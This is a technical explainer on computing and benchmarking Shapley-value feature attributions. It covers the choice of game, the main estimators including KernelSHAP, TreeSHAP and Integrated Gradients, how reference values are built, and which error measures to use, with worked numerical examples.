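# Comparing Feature-Attribution Methods by Speed and Accuracy Together

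## What does a feature-attribution method compute, and why is it costly?

Feature-attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Suppose a bank's model takes an applicant's income, debts, age and postcode and returns a credit score. A feature-attribution method divides that applicant's score among the four features, giving each a number. Her income might add points, for example, and her debts might subtract them. The methods covered here are post-hoc, meaning that they explain a trained model without changing it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes this problem from two others that people often confuse with it, neither of which an attribution resolves. The first is whether a person can follow the model's workings at all, and the second is the causal question of what would happen to the applicant's prospects if her income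 actually rose.

Attribution is easy for a linear model because the score is a sum of terms, each a coefficient times a feature. A feature's share is its own term, measured from some reference level. Attribution is harder for tree ensembles (many decision trees whose outputs add up) and neural networks, because the effect of one feature can depend on the others. For example, high debts might lower an applicant's score by forty points if her income is low, but not at all if it is high. Part of the score then comes from income and debts jointly, and a method that gives one number per feature needs a rule for splitting that part.

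### The Shapley value

The best-known rule comes from cooperative game theory. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) introduces it with the example of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees turn up. To pay employees by this rule, the company needs to know its profit for every possible set of employees. It then uses those profits to calculate how much each employee adds to the sets that lack them.

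In feature attribution the features take the place of the employees. A coalition is a subset of the features that counts as present while the rest count as absent. The value function, or game, written $v$, gives the model's output for every coalition. With $d$ features in all, forming the set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

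where $|S|$ is the number of features in the coalition $S$. The difference on the right is the marginal contribution of feature $i$ to $S$: the change in output on adding $i$. The fraction in front is a weight with a simple meaning. Put all $d$ features in a random order and add them one at a time; the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So the Shapley value is also a feature's average marginal contribution over all $d!$ orderings, which is usually the easier way to think about it.

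Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, set out the four axioms behind the formula. In the terms of feature attribution they are:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the output with every feature present minus the output with none. (The word has nothing to do with speed.)
- Symmetry: two features that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them get the same attribution.
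- Null player: a feature whose marginal contribution to every coalition is zero gets zero.
- Linearity: if one game is the sum of two others, a feature's attribution in it is the sum of its attributions in the two.

Shapley proved that the formula above is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. Anyone who accepts the axioms and has chosen a game must therefore divide the output this way.

### A game worked by hand

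Suppose there are three features, with the following values: $v(\varnothing)=0$, $v(1)=6$, $v(2)=3$, $v(3)=0$, $v(1,2)=12$, $v(1,3)=6$, $v(2,3)=6$ and $v(1,2,3)=15$. The features can be added in six orders. In the order 1, 2, 3, adding feature 1 raises the output from 0 to 6, adding feature 2 raises it from 6 to 12, and adding feature 3 raises it from 12 to 15.

| Ordering | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
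|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 7.5 | 6 | 1.5 |

The subset formula gives the same numbers. For feature 1, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each of the two single-feature coalitions and 1/3 for the coalition of features 2 and 3, so its attribution is 6/3 + 9/6 + 6/6 + 9/3 = 7.5. The three attributions add up to 15, as the efficiency property requires.

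Feature 3 is worth nothing by itself, but it gets 1.5 because it adds value when combined with feature 2. Features 1 and 2 are worth 6 and 3 separately and 12 together, a surplus of 3. Features 2 and 3 are worth 3 and 0 separately and 6 together, also a surplus of 3. No other combination adds any further surplus. The Shapley value splits each surplus equally between the two features that produce it, so feature 1 gets 6 + 1.5 = 7.5, feature 2 gets 3 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 6, and feature 3 gets 0 + 1.5 = 1.5.

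### Three ways to fill in an absent feature

The worked example listed the values of $v$. A real model comes with no such list, and most models cannot run on an input with missing features, so computing $v$ requires a rule for replacing the absent features. Three rules are common.

The simplest way to represent absent features uses a single baseline input $x'$, such as all zeros or the average of the data. Present features keep their values from the input $x$ being explained, and absent ones take theirs from the baseline: $v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$, where $\bar S$ is the set of absent features. Each coalition then requires one model evaluation, meaning one run of the model on one input. The baseline is hard to choose because it affects the attributions. Chen and colleagues give an example of a linear model with an all-zeros baseline. For the same model and the same man, the attribution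 for gender is 0 if the data code male as 0, and −10 if they code male as 1.

A second rule draws the absent features from their marginal distribution, which ignores the values of the present ones. In practice one takes a background sample of rows from the data, copies the absent features from each row in turn, runs the model each time and averages the outputs. The result is the average of the baseline games over those rows. (Many papers call this version "interventional".)

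The third rule draws the absent features from their conditional distribution given the present ones: $v(S)$ is the average of $f(X)$ over inputs $X$ with $X_S = x_S$. If the applicant's income is present and high, the rule fills in debts and a postcode typical of high earners. This avoids unrealistic combinations, such as a newborn with a pension. It is also much harder to compute because the conditional distribution is typically unknown and has to be approximated across the coalitions, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out.

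These three games have different Shapley values even when everything else is the same. For example, let the model be $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which does not depend on the second feature. Half the rows in the data are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), so the two features are always equal. The input being explained is (1, 1).

| Rule for absent features | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(1)$ | $v(2)$ | $v(1,2)$ | Shapley values |
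|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | (0.5, 0) |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0.25, 0.25) |

Under the conditional rule, the unused feature gets as much credit as the one the model uses, because knowing $x_2$ is as informative as knowing $x_1$. The null-player axiom still holds because it concerns contributions to $v$, and the second feature does contribute to this $v$. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same effect in a linear model fitted to records of 442 diabetes patients. The data had ten features, of which the model used only three. Conditional Shapley values also gave credit to the other seven, while baseline Shapley values gave them zero. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the existence of many Shapley values leaves the uniqueness theorem with little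 force, because the theorem determines how to divide credit within a given game but not which game to use.

Researchers still disagree about whether it is a fault to credit a correlated feature that the model doesn't use, and the answer depends on what the explanation is for. Two methods that fill in absent features differently have different correct answers, so the gap between their outputs doesn't measure how accurate either one is. The marginal and conditional games coincide when the features are statistically independent, but real features seldom are.

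The term "SHAP value" is also ambiguous. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the term and defined SHAP values through conditional expectations. To make them computable, it then suggested assuming that features are independent, which turns the conditional game into the marginal one. Researchers who report SHAP values therefore need to specify which game they used.

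### Where the cost comes from

The formula needs $v$ for every coalition, and $d$ features have $2^d$ coalitions, so each additional feature doubles the number of evaluations. Three features needed eight. At one millisecond per coalition, a single explanation takes about 17.5 minutes with 20 features (1,048,576 coalitions) and about 12.4 days with 30.

Those figures assume that each coalition takes one model evaluation, as in the baseline game. In the marginal game with a background sample of 100 rows, each coalition takes 100 evaluations, so 20 features take 29 hours and 30 features about 3.4 years. The conditional game is hard to estimate by averaging the model's output over the data rows that match the present features, because the only matching row may be the one being explained. As Chen and colleagues remark, hardly anyone in a dataset is exactly 5.879 feet tall. Most practical approaches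 instead fit an additional statistical model of the data, or of the explained model's output with features withheld, which introduces its own errors and takes time to train.

Exact Shapley values can be computed efficiently for some models. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) maps out which combinations of model, game and data distribution are tractable. For linear regression, single decision trees and tree ensembles used for regression, the baseline and marginal versions take polynomial time, so the running time does not grow exponentially with the number of features. For the same models, the conditional version is NP-hard when the distribution is that of a finite dataset, which means that no known algorithm stays fast in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. For the neural networks studied,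 even the baseline game, the simplest of the three, is intractable. These are worst-case results and do not rule out good approximations, which most of the methods below provide.

### Ways round the cost

An estimator approximates the Shapley values of a given game from limited computation, and its budget is the number of coalitions it may evaluate for one explanation. The most direct estimator, permutation sampling, averages over a few random orderings instead of all $d!$. Each ordering needs only $d+1$ coalition values and yields a marginal contribution for every feature. In the three-feature game, sampling the orderings 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 1 gives attributions of (7.5, 4.5, 3). These add up to the correct total of 15, but two of the three are wrong by 1.5. The error falls only with the square root of the number of orderings, so halving it takes about four times as many. Antithetic sampling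 can reduce the error with little extra computation by pairing each ordering with its reverse. Any such pair gives the exact answer in the three-feature game, because no surplus there involves more than two features. In larger models, pairing only tends to reduce the error.

KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, turns the problem into a weighted regression. It looks for one number per feature such that the sums of these numbers over coalitions come as close as possible to $v$, with an exact match for the empty and the full coalition. If the squared error for a coalition of $s$ features carries the weight

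$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}$$

then the best-fitting numbers are the Shapley values. That holds when the regression covers all coalitions. KernelSHAP fits it to a sample, and every coalition in the sample helps to determine every feature's number. Like permutation sampling it needs nothing from the model except outputs, so it works on any model, and it gives slightly different answers on each run.

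Algorithms for one model class use the model's structure to avoid sampling. TreeSHAP is the main example. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) observed that a single pass down a tree can track the proportion of coalitions of each size that would end up in each leaf. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, over $M$ features, this cuts the running time from the order of $TL2^M$ to the order of $TLD^2$. They reported taking 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 over 100 features, a case with about $10^{30}$ coalitions. "TreeSHAP" refers to two algorithms. One is exact for the baseline and marginal games. The other, the 2018 version, fills in absent features according to how many training rows went down each branch, and Chen and colleagues class it as a biased estimate of the conditional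 Shapley values.

Amortized explainers do most of their computation before the first explanation, by training a neural network to output attributions directly. Explaining a new input then takes a single pass through that network. FastSHAP, the best-known amortized explainer, trains its network on the same regression problem as KernelSHAP, but across many inputs. Its outputs approximate the Shapley values and would match them exactly if the network were perfectly trained.

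Gradient methods leave coalitions behind. Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, moves in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and adds up the model's gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

A computer approximates the integral in Integrated Gradients with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations are usually enough to come within 5%. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, a single ordering in permutation sampling takes about 10,000 runs of the network. The attributions from Integrated Gradients add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, as baseline Shapley values do, but the method approximates a related quantity, the Aumann–Shapley value, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed by extending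 the Shapley value to games with infinitely many negligibly small players. For example, Sundararajan and Najmi consider $f = (x_1 + x_2)^3$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (5, 1). Integrated Gradients divides the total of 216 into 180 and 36, while the baseline Shapley value divides it into 170 and 46, and using more gradient steps would not remove this difference. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms that each single out Integrated Gradients within a class of methods, after other work had found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims.

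All these methods return a list of $d$ numbers, and you can't tell from the list how long it took to compute or which game it belongs to. Any comparison between the methods has to measure both how far the output is from the target and how much computation it took.

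## What counts as the right answer, and how is distance from it measured?

Researchers measure an estimator's error by comparing its output with reference Shapley values for the same game, which are either exact or estimated with much more computation. Both must use the same model, input, rule for absent features, background rows (if the rule uses any), and output scale, since a probability and its log-odds give different games. In the two-feature example above, the marginal game has Shapley values (0.5, 0) and the conditional game has (0.25, 0.25). A perfect estimator of the marginal game would have a mean squared error (the squared difference averaged over the features) of 0.0625 against the conditional reference, and more computation would not reduce it.

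### Enumeration and stored games

The most trustworthy reference comes from evaluating every coalition and applying the Shapley formula, but this becomes impractical as features are added, because each one doubles the number of coalitions. *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) compared sampling algorithms with exact values only on the smaller of its datasets, using just 50 test inputs. At one millisecond per coalition, 50 inputs with 20 features each would take over 14 hours. *BONES* (Napolitano and Cagliero, 2024), a benchmark for neural-network estimators of Shapley values, includes five tabular datasets with 6 to 23 features, and an input with 23 features has 8,388,608 coalitions.

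Enumeration gives exact Shapley values only for the game it is run on. If the marginal game uses a background sample of 100 rows to stand in for a whole population, enumeration gives the exact Shapley values of the game defined by those 100 rows, and a different 100 rows would give slightly different values. This doesn't matter for comparing estimators as long as they all use the same rows, but it does matter to anyone who wants the attributions for the population.

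Researchers can also compute the value of every coalition in a game once and save the values to a file. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) did this for games with up to 16 players, or at most 65,536 coalitions each, in *shapiq*, a Python package for Shapley values and feature interactions. An estimator under test then looks up coalition values in the file instead of running the model, and the exact Shapley values come from the same file. The collection covers 100 games in 2,042 configurations. Some games explain single predictions, while others divide a model's performance among its training data or among the members of an ensemble.

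With stored games, every estimator is tested on identical coalition values, computed with the same background rows, and anyone can repeat the test without the original model. Researchers can also run many repetitions with different random seeds, because a lookup takes almost no time. However, stored games have to be small. Sixteen features is plenty for a credit model but far too few for the pixels of an image or the words of a long review, and an estimator's performance on small games may not carry over to large ones.

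### Exact algorithms for trees and product games

For some model classes, an algorithm can compute the exact values without evaluating every coalition, so the reference can cover many more features. Muschalik and colleagues use one such algorithm, TreeSHAP-IQ, as the reference for tree ensembles with more than 16 features.

For tree models, the reference values and the estimates being graded may come from different games. *Shapley Values* (2025), a paper on sampling orderings and coalitions in pairs, notes that TreeSHAP's results differ from those of the usual sampling methods mainly because TreeSHAP uses a conditional game, while those methods typically use the marginal one. This applies to the 2018 version of TreeSHAP. A researcher who uses its output to grade KernelSHAP on background data will see KernelSHAP's error fall at first and then level off, and may blame the estimator for error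 caused by the difference between the games. The version of TreeSHAP that takes a background sample avoids this problem, provided both methods get the same sample.

Exact references also exist for product games, in which the value of a coalition is a product with one factor per feature. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, give a method for them. In the simplest case a present feature $j$ contributes a factor $u_j$ and an absent one contributes 1, so that $v(S) = \prod_{j\in S} u_j$. The Shapley value is then a one-dimensional integral:

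$$\phi_i = (u_i - 1)\int_0^1 \prod_{j\neq i}\bigl(1 - t + t\,u_j\bigr)\,dt$$

To see where this comes from, let each feature arrive at a random moment between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The features then arrive in a uniformly random order, so the Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in $v$ when it arrives. If it arrives at time $t$, each other feature has already arrived with probability $t$, so the chance that exactly the members of $S$ are present is $t^{|S|}(1-t)^{d-|S|-1}$. Integrating this over $t$ gives the Shapley weight $|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!/d!$. Because the features arrive independently, the expected product at time $t$ is the product of the expected factors, each equal to $1-t+t\,u_j$. Adding feature $i$ multiplies the product by $u_i$, which changes it by $(u_i - 1)$ times its previous value.

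The integrand is a product of $d-1$ terms that are each linear in $t$, so it is a polynomial of degree at most $d-1$. Gauss–Legendre quadrature replaces the integral with a weighted sum of the integrand's values at $m$ points, called nodes, and is exact for polynomials of degree up to $2m-1$. The nodes are the zeros of a polynomial $P$ of degree $m$ whose product with any polynomial of lower degree integrates to zero. Dividing a polynomial of degree up to $2m-1$ by $P$ gives a quotient and a remainder, both of degree at most $m-1$. The quotient times $P$ integrates to zero and vanishes at every node, so the integral and the weighted sum depend only on the remainder. With the right weights, $m$ nodes integrate any polynomial of degree at most $m-1$ exactly, so the two are equal. The quadrature is therefore exact for this integrand when $2m-1 \ge d-1$, and $\lceil d/2 \rceil$ nodes are enough.

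With two features, one node at $t = 1/2$ is enough. If $u_1 = 2$ and $u_2 = 3$, the coalition values are 1, 2, 3 and 6. The formula gives $\phi_1 = 1 \times (1 - \tfrac12 + \tfrac32) = 2$ and $\phi_2 = 2 \times (1 - \tfrac12 + 1) = 3$. Averaging over the two orderings gives the same values, which add up to 6 − 1 = 5.

In real models, the factor for an absent feature is seldom 1. In the baseline game, it is the factor that the baseline input produces. For the marginal game, QuadraSHAP uses each background row as the baseline in turn and averages the results. The method covers Poisson regression, Cox survival models, some kernel methods, and rule and tree ensembles. It covers logistic regression only when explaining the odds. There is no general efficient algorithm for explaining probabilities, so a QuadraSHAP reference for a logistic model cannot be used to grade an estimator that explains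 them.

Mohammadi and colleagues also derive an error bound for using fewer nodes. The user sets a tolerance for the largest error in any feature, and the method calculates in advance how many nodes will guarantee it. They tested this on a Cox model that predicts the survival of brain-tumour patients from 396,065 methylation measurements. The exact setting needed 198,033 nodes and took 311 seconds per explanation on a GPU. With a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, the method needed 41 to 53 nodes and took 0.36 seconds, and the largest difference from the exact result was $1.75\times10^{-7}$.

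The guarantee holds in exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Multiplying hundreds of thousands of factors can exceed the range of ordinary floating-point numbers, so the method adds logarithms instead, though some rounding error remains. In the brain-tumour experiment, the largest difference was $1.75\times10^{-7}$ at tolerances of $10^{-1}$, $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-6}$, which suggests that most of it was rounding error. An error this small is irrelevant when the estimators under test are wrong in the third decimal place, but it would matter when comparing two nearly exact methods.

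### Synthetic games with known answers

A researcher can also build a game whose Shapley values are obvious. The usual building block is the unanimity game, which has value 1 if every feature in some set $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, each feature in $T$ gets $1/|T|$, and every other feature gets 0. For a weighted sum of unanimity games, each feature's Shapley value is the same weighted sum of its shares, however many features there are.

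The three-feature game above is a weighted sum of four unanimity games, one for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone, and one for each of the two pairs that produce a surplus. Muschalik and colleagues also use sums of unanimity games to get reference values for games with more than 16 players.

The weakness is that whoever designs the game also decides how hard it is for each estimator. If no set $T$ has more than two members, as in the three-feature game, antithetic sampling is exact after a single pair of orderings and beats every estimator that needs more samples. Adding sets of five or ten members can overturn that result. Muschalik and colleagues found that the best estimator varied greatly between applications, and that regression-based estimators performed worse when many players interacted. A synthetic benchmark is useful for catching programming errors and studying one kind of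 difficulty at a time, but it is weak evidence of accuracy on real models unless its interactions resemble theirs.

### Long sampling runs

None of these options is available for a neural network with hundreds of features, so researchers run a sampling estimator for much longer than any method under test and use its output as the reference. They have to decide how long a run is enough.

For permutation sampling, the expected mean squared error has a simple form, which Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, state for a wider class of unbiased samplers. With $M$ independent orderings it is

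$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{MSE}] = \frac{1}{dM}\sum_{i=1}^d \sigma_i^2$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of feature $i$'s marginal contribution across orderings. In the three-feature game the variances are 2.25, 6 and 2.25, so the expected error is 3.5/$M$. A run of 25 orderings would have an expected mean squared error of 0.14, and bringing it down to 0.001 would take 3,500 orderings.

In practice, the variances have to be estimated from the run itself. If $s_i$ is the standard deviation of feature $i$'s sampled marginal contributions, the feature's attribution has a standard error of about $s_i/\sqrt{M}$. The calculation relies on the attribution estimates being roughly normally distributed in long runs, which *Shapley Values* proves for sampling versions of both permutation sampling and KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP needs a different formula for the standard error because its estimate comes from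 a regression.

There are also guarantees that need only the range of the game's values, as Rozemberczki and colleagues describe in their survey, but they are very cautious. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019), which treats training examples as the players, gives a sufficient number of orderings for $N$ players, a range of $r$, a total error of at most $\epsilon$ (measured as Euclidean distance) and a failure probability of $\delta$:

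$$T \ge \frac{2r^2N}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

For 20 features, a model output between 0 and 1, an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 2.7 million orderings. These need about 56 million coalition values, whereas evaluating every coalition once would take about a million and give the exact answer. The bound has to hold for the worst possible game. Standard errors from the run are approximate, but they are much more informative about the game at hand.

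### What noise in the reference does

Let $e_i = \hat\phi_i - \phi_i$ be the true error of an estimate for feature $i$, and let the reference be $r_i = \phi_i + \eta_i$, where $\eta_i$ is the reference's own error. The measured difference is $\hat\phi_i - r_i = e_i - \eta_i$, and its expected square is

$$\mathbb{E}[(e_i-\eta_i)^2] = \mathbb{E}[e_i^2] + \mathbb{E}[\eta_i^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[e_i\eta_i]$$

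If the reference is unbiased and its errors are independent of the estimate's, the last term is zero. The reference's mean squared error then adds to every measured error.

Suppose two methods have true errors of $1\times10^{-4}$ and $4\times10^{-4}$, and the reference has an error of $2\times10^{-4}$. The measured errors will be about $3\times10^{-4}$ and $6\times10^{-4}$. The better method still ranks first, and the difference is still $3\times10^{-4}$, but the weaker method's error now looks only twice as large instead of four times. This distortion grows as the methods become more accurate. Even an exact method would show an error of $2\times10^{-4}$, a third of the weaker method's measured error. To keep the distortion of the best method's error below 10%, the reference's error must be less than a tenth of that method's. A reference computed by permutation sampling would therefore need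 more than ten times as many orderings as permutation sampling needs to match the best method's accuracy.

*Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023) trains an amortized explainer for text classifiers and uses permutation sampling with 25 orderings as a proxy for the exact Shapley values. It also shows that such estimates are very noisy. The top-ranked words often overlap little between random seeds, especially in long texts, and eliminating this instability takes thousands of model evaluations.

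Two runs of the reference, the 25-ordering estimator, had a mean squared difference of $1.90\times10^{-2}$ on one of the study's datasets and $6.64\times10^{-3}$ on the other. When two independent runs are equally noisy, their mean squared difference is twice the error of each, so the reference's error was about $9.5\times10^{-3}$ and $3.3\times10^{-3}$. On the first dataset, the amortized explainer's measured error was $9.59\times10^{-3}$, almost all of which could be noise in the reference. The explainer may therefore be much more accurate than its score suggests, but we can't tell how much more from these figures.

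Noise also lowers correlations. On the first dataset, the rankings from two runs had a correlation of 0.75. A method that returned the exact Shapley values would have a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$ with either run, by the usual formula for correlations between noisy measurements, which is only approximate for ranks. A score of 0.8 against this reference is therefore close to the best any method could get. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a dissertation that includes the study as a chapter, still computes rank correlations against the 25-ordering estimates.

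A second reference run allows a simple correction for noise. Half the mean squared difference between two independent runs estimates the noise variance in each, and subtracting it from the measured squared errors removes the distortion on average. Another option is to multiply the estimate's difference from one run by its difference from the other. If the two runs' errors are independent of each other and of the estimate, the product has an expected value of exactly $e_i^2$. Neither correction makes a comparison reliable when the noise is much larger than the errors of interest, because the result is then a small difference between two large, uncertain numbers and can even be negative.

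### References that share errors with a competitor

The derivation so far assumed that $\mathbb{E}[e_i\eta_i]$ is zero. If the estimate and the reference tend to err in the same direction, that term is positive and the measured error is too small.

This happens most obviously when the estimate and the reference share samples. Suppose the reference averages $M$ orderings and the estimate averages the first $k$ of them. For a feature with variance $\sigma^2$, the true error of the estimate is $\sigma^2/k$, but the measured error is only $\sigma^2/k - \sigma^2/M$. An equally accurate method with its own samples would have a measured error of $\sigma^2/k + \sigma^2/M$. In the three-feature game with $M = 1{,}000$ and $k = 500$, both methods have a true error of 0.007, but the measured error is 0.0035 for the method that shares samples and 0.0105 for the other. This can happen unintentionally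 when a researcher runs the same sampler twice with the same random seed, once briefly and once for longer.

A reference computed with a competing method may also share that method's bias. *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* describes a sampler with two settings, $M$ and $Q$, that converges to the exact Shapley values only if both grow. With $M$ fixed at 2, it converges to an approximation. If a long run with $M$ fixed were used as the reference, the same sampler could match it perfectly, while an exact method would show an error.

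Napolitano and Cagliero let users choose either exact Shapley values or estimates from Unbiased KernelSHAP as the reference, and Unbiased KernelSHAP is also one of the methods in their benchmark. This overlap is less of a concern if the reference run is long, the estimator is unbiased and the two runs use different seeds, because their errors are then independent. Readers need to know that all three conditions hold before trusting a result in which Unbiased KernelSHAP does well. There is no reason to risk using estimates as the reference when exact values can be computed by enumeration.

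Several checks can show whether a sampled reference has converged, and they catch different faults:

- Run the reference twice with different seeds and compare the runs, using the same accuracy measure as in the main comparison. This reveals sampling noise but not bias, since both runs would share it.
- Plot the difference between independent runs as the number of samples grows. For ordinary random sampling the mean squared difference should fall in proportion to the number of samples. The sampler with $M$ fixed at 2 would pass this test while approaching the wrong values.
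- Apply the same code to a smaller problem where enumeration is possible. This can detect bias, as well as mistakes such as the wrong background rows.
- Repeat the whole comparison with half of the reference's samples. If the ratios between the methods' errors change noticeably, the reference is still too noisy.

Every ordering in permutation sampling gives attributions that add up to the correct total, so checking the total does not test whether the estimates have converged.

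### The accuracy measures

There are many ways to measure how far an estimate is from the reference. Suppose the reference is (7.5, 6, 1.5), from the three-feature game, and four methods return the following attributions.

| Estimate | Mean squared error | Normalised error | R² | Maximum error | Spearman correlation | Top-1 overlap | Efficiency violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6.5, 6.9, 1.6) | 0.61 | 0.019 | 0.91 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
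| (9.5, 5, 0.5) | 2.0 | 0.063 | 0.69 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (5, 5, 5) | 6.5 | 0.21 | 0 | 3.5 | undefined | depends on the tie | 0 |
| (10.5, 9, 4.5) | 9.0 | 0.29 | −0.38 | 3.0 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Mean squared error is $\frac1d\sum_i(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2$. For a randomised estimator, researchers average this over repeated runs. Its unit is the square of the output's unit, so many people prefer its square root. The estimate (6.5, 6.9, 1.6) has the lowest mean squared error, with errors of −1, 0.9 and 0.1, but it puts feature 2 ahead of feature 1. The estimate (9.5, 5, 0.5) has more than three times the mean squared error but gets the order right. Both measures are valid, but they disagree here because the correct values of features 1 and 2 are only 1.5 apart. Modest errors in opposite directions are enough to swap them, whereas (9.5, 5, 0.5) exaggerates the gap.

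Mean squared error depends on the scale of the output and the number of features. If a model's output of 15 comes equally from 1,000 features, each has a Shapley value of 0.015, and an explanation that assigns zero to every feature has a mean squared error of only 0.000225. Normalised error avoids this problem by dividing by the size of the reference. The version in the table is $\sum_i(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2/\sum_i\phi_i^2$, which equals 1 for an all-zero explanation. Other versions divide by the variance or range of the reference, so a paper that reports normalised error needs to give the formula.

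R² is $1 - \sum_i(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2/\sum_i(\phi_i-\bar\phi)^2$, where $\bar\phi$ is the mean of the reference attributions. A perfect estimate scores 1, one that assigns every feature the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Muschalik and colleagues report a different R², which measures how well sums of the attributions reproduce the coalition values. Even exact Shapley values usually score below 1 on this measure, because one number per feature can't represent interactions. In the three-feature game, they score about 0.86 if all eight coalitions are weighted equally.

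Maximum error is the largest value of $|\hat\phi_i-\phi_i|$ over the features. Mohammadi and colleagues state their tolerance as a maximum error. It is the strictest of the measures of size because one bad attribution makes it large, however accurate the others are.

Rank correlation compares only the order of the features. Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Kendall's version is the number of pairs of features in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Napolitano and Cagliero use Kendall's version for tabular data, alongside the sum of absolute errors and the Euclidean distance. The estimate (6.5, 6.9, 1.6) puts one pair out of three in the wrong order, so its Kendall correlation is 1/3 and its Spearman correlation is 0.5. Researchers must also say whether they rank the features by signed value or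 by magnitude, because a debt that lowers a credit score by forty points comes last by signed value but perhaps first by magnitude.

Rank correlation can be misleading when there are many features. In a 300-word review, perhaps ten words have attributions clearly different from zero. The order of the other 290 is mostly noise and hardly anyone cares about it, but it largely determines the correlation.

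Top-$k$ overlap is the proportion of the $k$ highest-ranked features in the reference that are also among the $k$ highest in the estimate. Muschalik and colleagues report it for $k=5$ as Precision@5. Its level depends on $k$ and the number of features $d$. For example, picking 5 features out of 10 at random gives an average overlap of 0.5. Kolpaczki and colleagues call this measure ratio precision and also use a stricter one, binary precision, which is 1 if the whole set is correct and 0 otherwise. In both of their measures, if two features tie for $k$-th place in the reference, either one counts as correct.

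Overlap scores a near miss the same as a large mistake. The inclusion–exclusion error, which Kolpaczki and colleagues also report, measures the size of the mistake. It is the smallest $\epsilon$ such that every chosen feature has a Shapley value at most $\epsilon$ below the $k$-th highest value, and every rejected feature has one at most $\epsilon$ above it. With $k=1$, the estimate (6.5, 6.9, 1.6) selects feature 2, whose Shapley value is 6. The highest Shapley value is 7.5, so the error is 1.5. Choosing feature 3 would give an error of 6.

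Kolpaczki and colleagues found that the estimators with the lowest mean squared error are not always the best at finding the top features. This is because, for the samplers they study, expected mean squared error depends only on the variance of each feature's estimate. The ranking of two features depends on the difference between their estimates, and the variance of that difference also depends on how the two errors vary together. If both estimates are too high in one run and too low in the next, the features stay in the right order. In the estimate (10.5, 9, 4.5), an extreme case, each attribution is exactly 3 too high, so the estimate has the worst mean squared error in the table but ranks the features perfectly.

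### What a correct total proves

Efficiency violation is $\bigl|\sum_i\hat\phi_i - (v(N)-v(\varnothing))\bigr|$, the gap between the sum of the attributions and the amount they should add up to. It takes much less computation than the other measures because it requires no reference, only the values of the full and empty coalitions.

A large violation proves that an estimate is wrong. If the attributions miss the total by $g$, their mean error is $\pm g/d$, so their mean squared error is at least $(g/d)^2$. For (10.5, 9, 4.5), this bound is $(9/3)^2 = 9$, which is the estimate's entire mean squared error. Spreading the gap equally over the features always removes exactly this part of the error, so here it corrects the worst estimate in the table completely.

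An estimate can have zero efficiency violation and still contain no information about which feature matters. For example, dividing the total of 15 equally among the three features gives (5, 5, 5), which requires evaluating only the full and empty coalitions. KernelSHAP and permutation sampling satisfy efficiency by construction, so a small violation for either of them only confirms that the code works. The measure is useful for methods that don't enforce the total, such as some amortized explainers, but even there it misses errors that cancel out.

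### Choosing a measure for the use

The right measure depends on how the attributions will be used. If a bank tells applicants how many points each factor added or subtracted, the size of the error in points matters, so root mean squared error is suitable, together with the maximum error if each figure has to be reliable. A bank that lists only the four main reasons for a refusal should measure top-4 overlap. It should also measure the inclusion–exclusion error, because swapping two reasons of almost equal weight does little harm.

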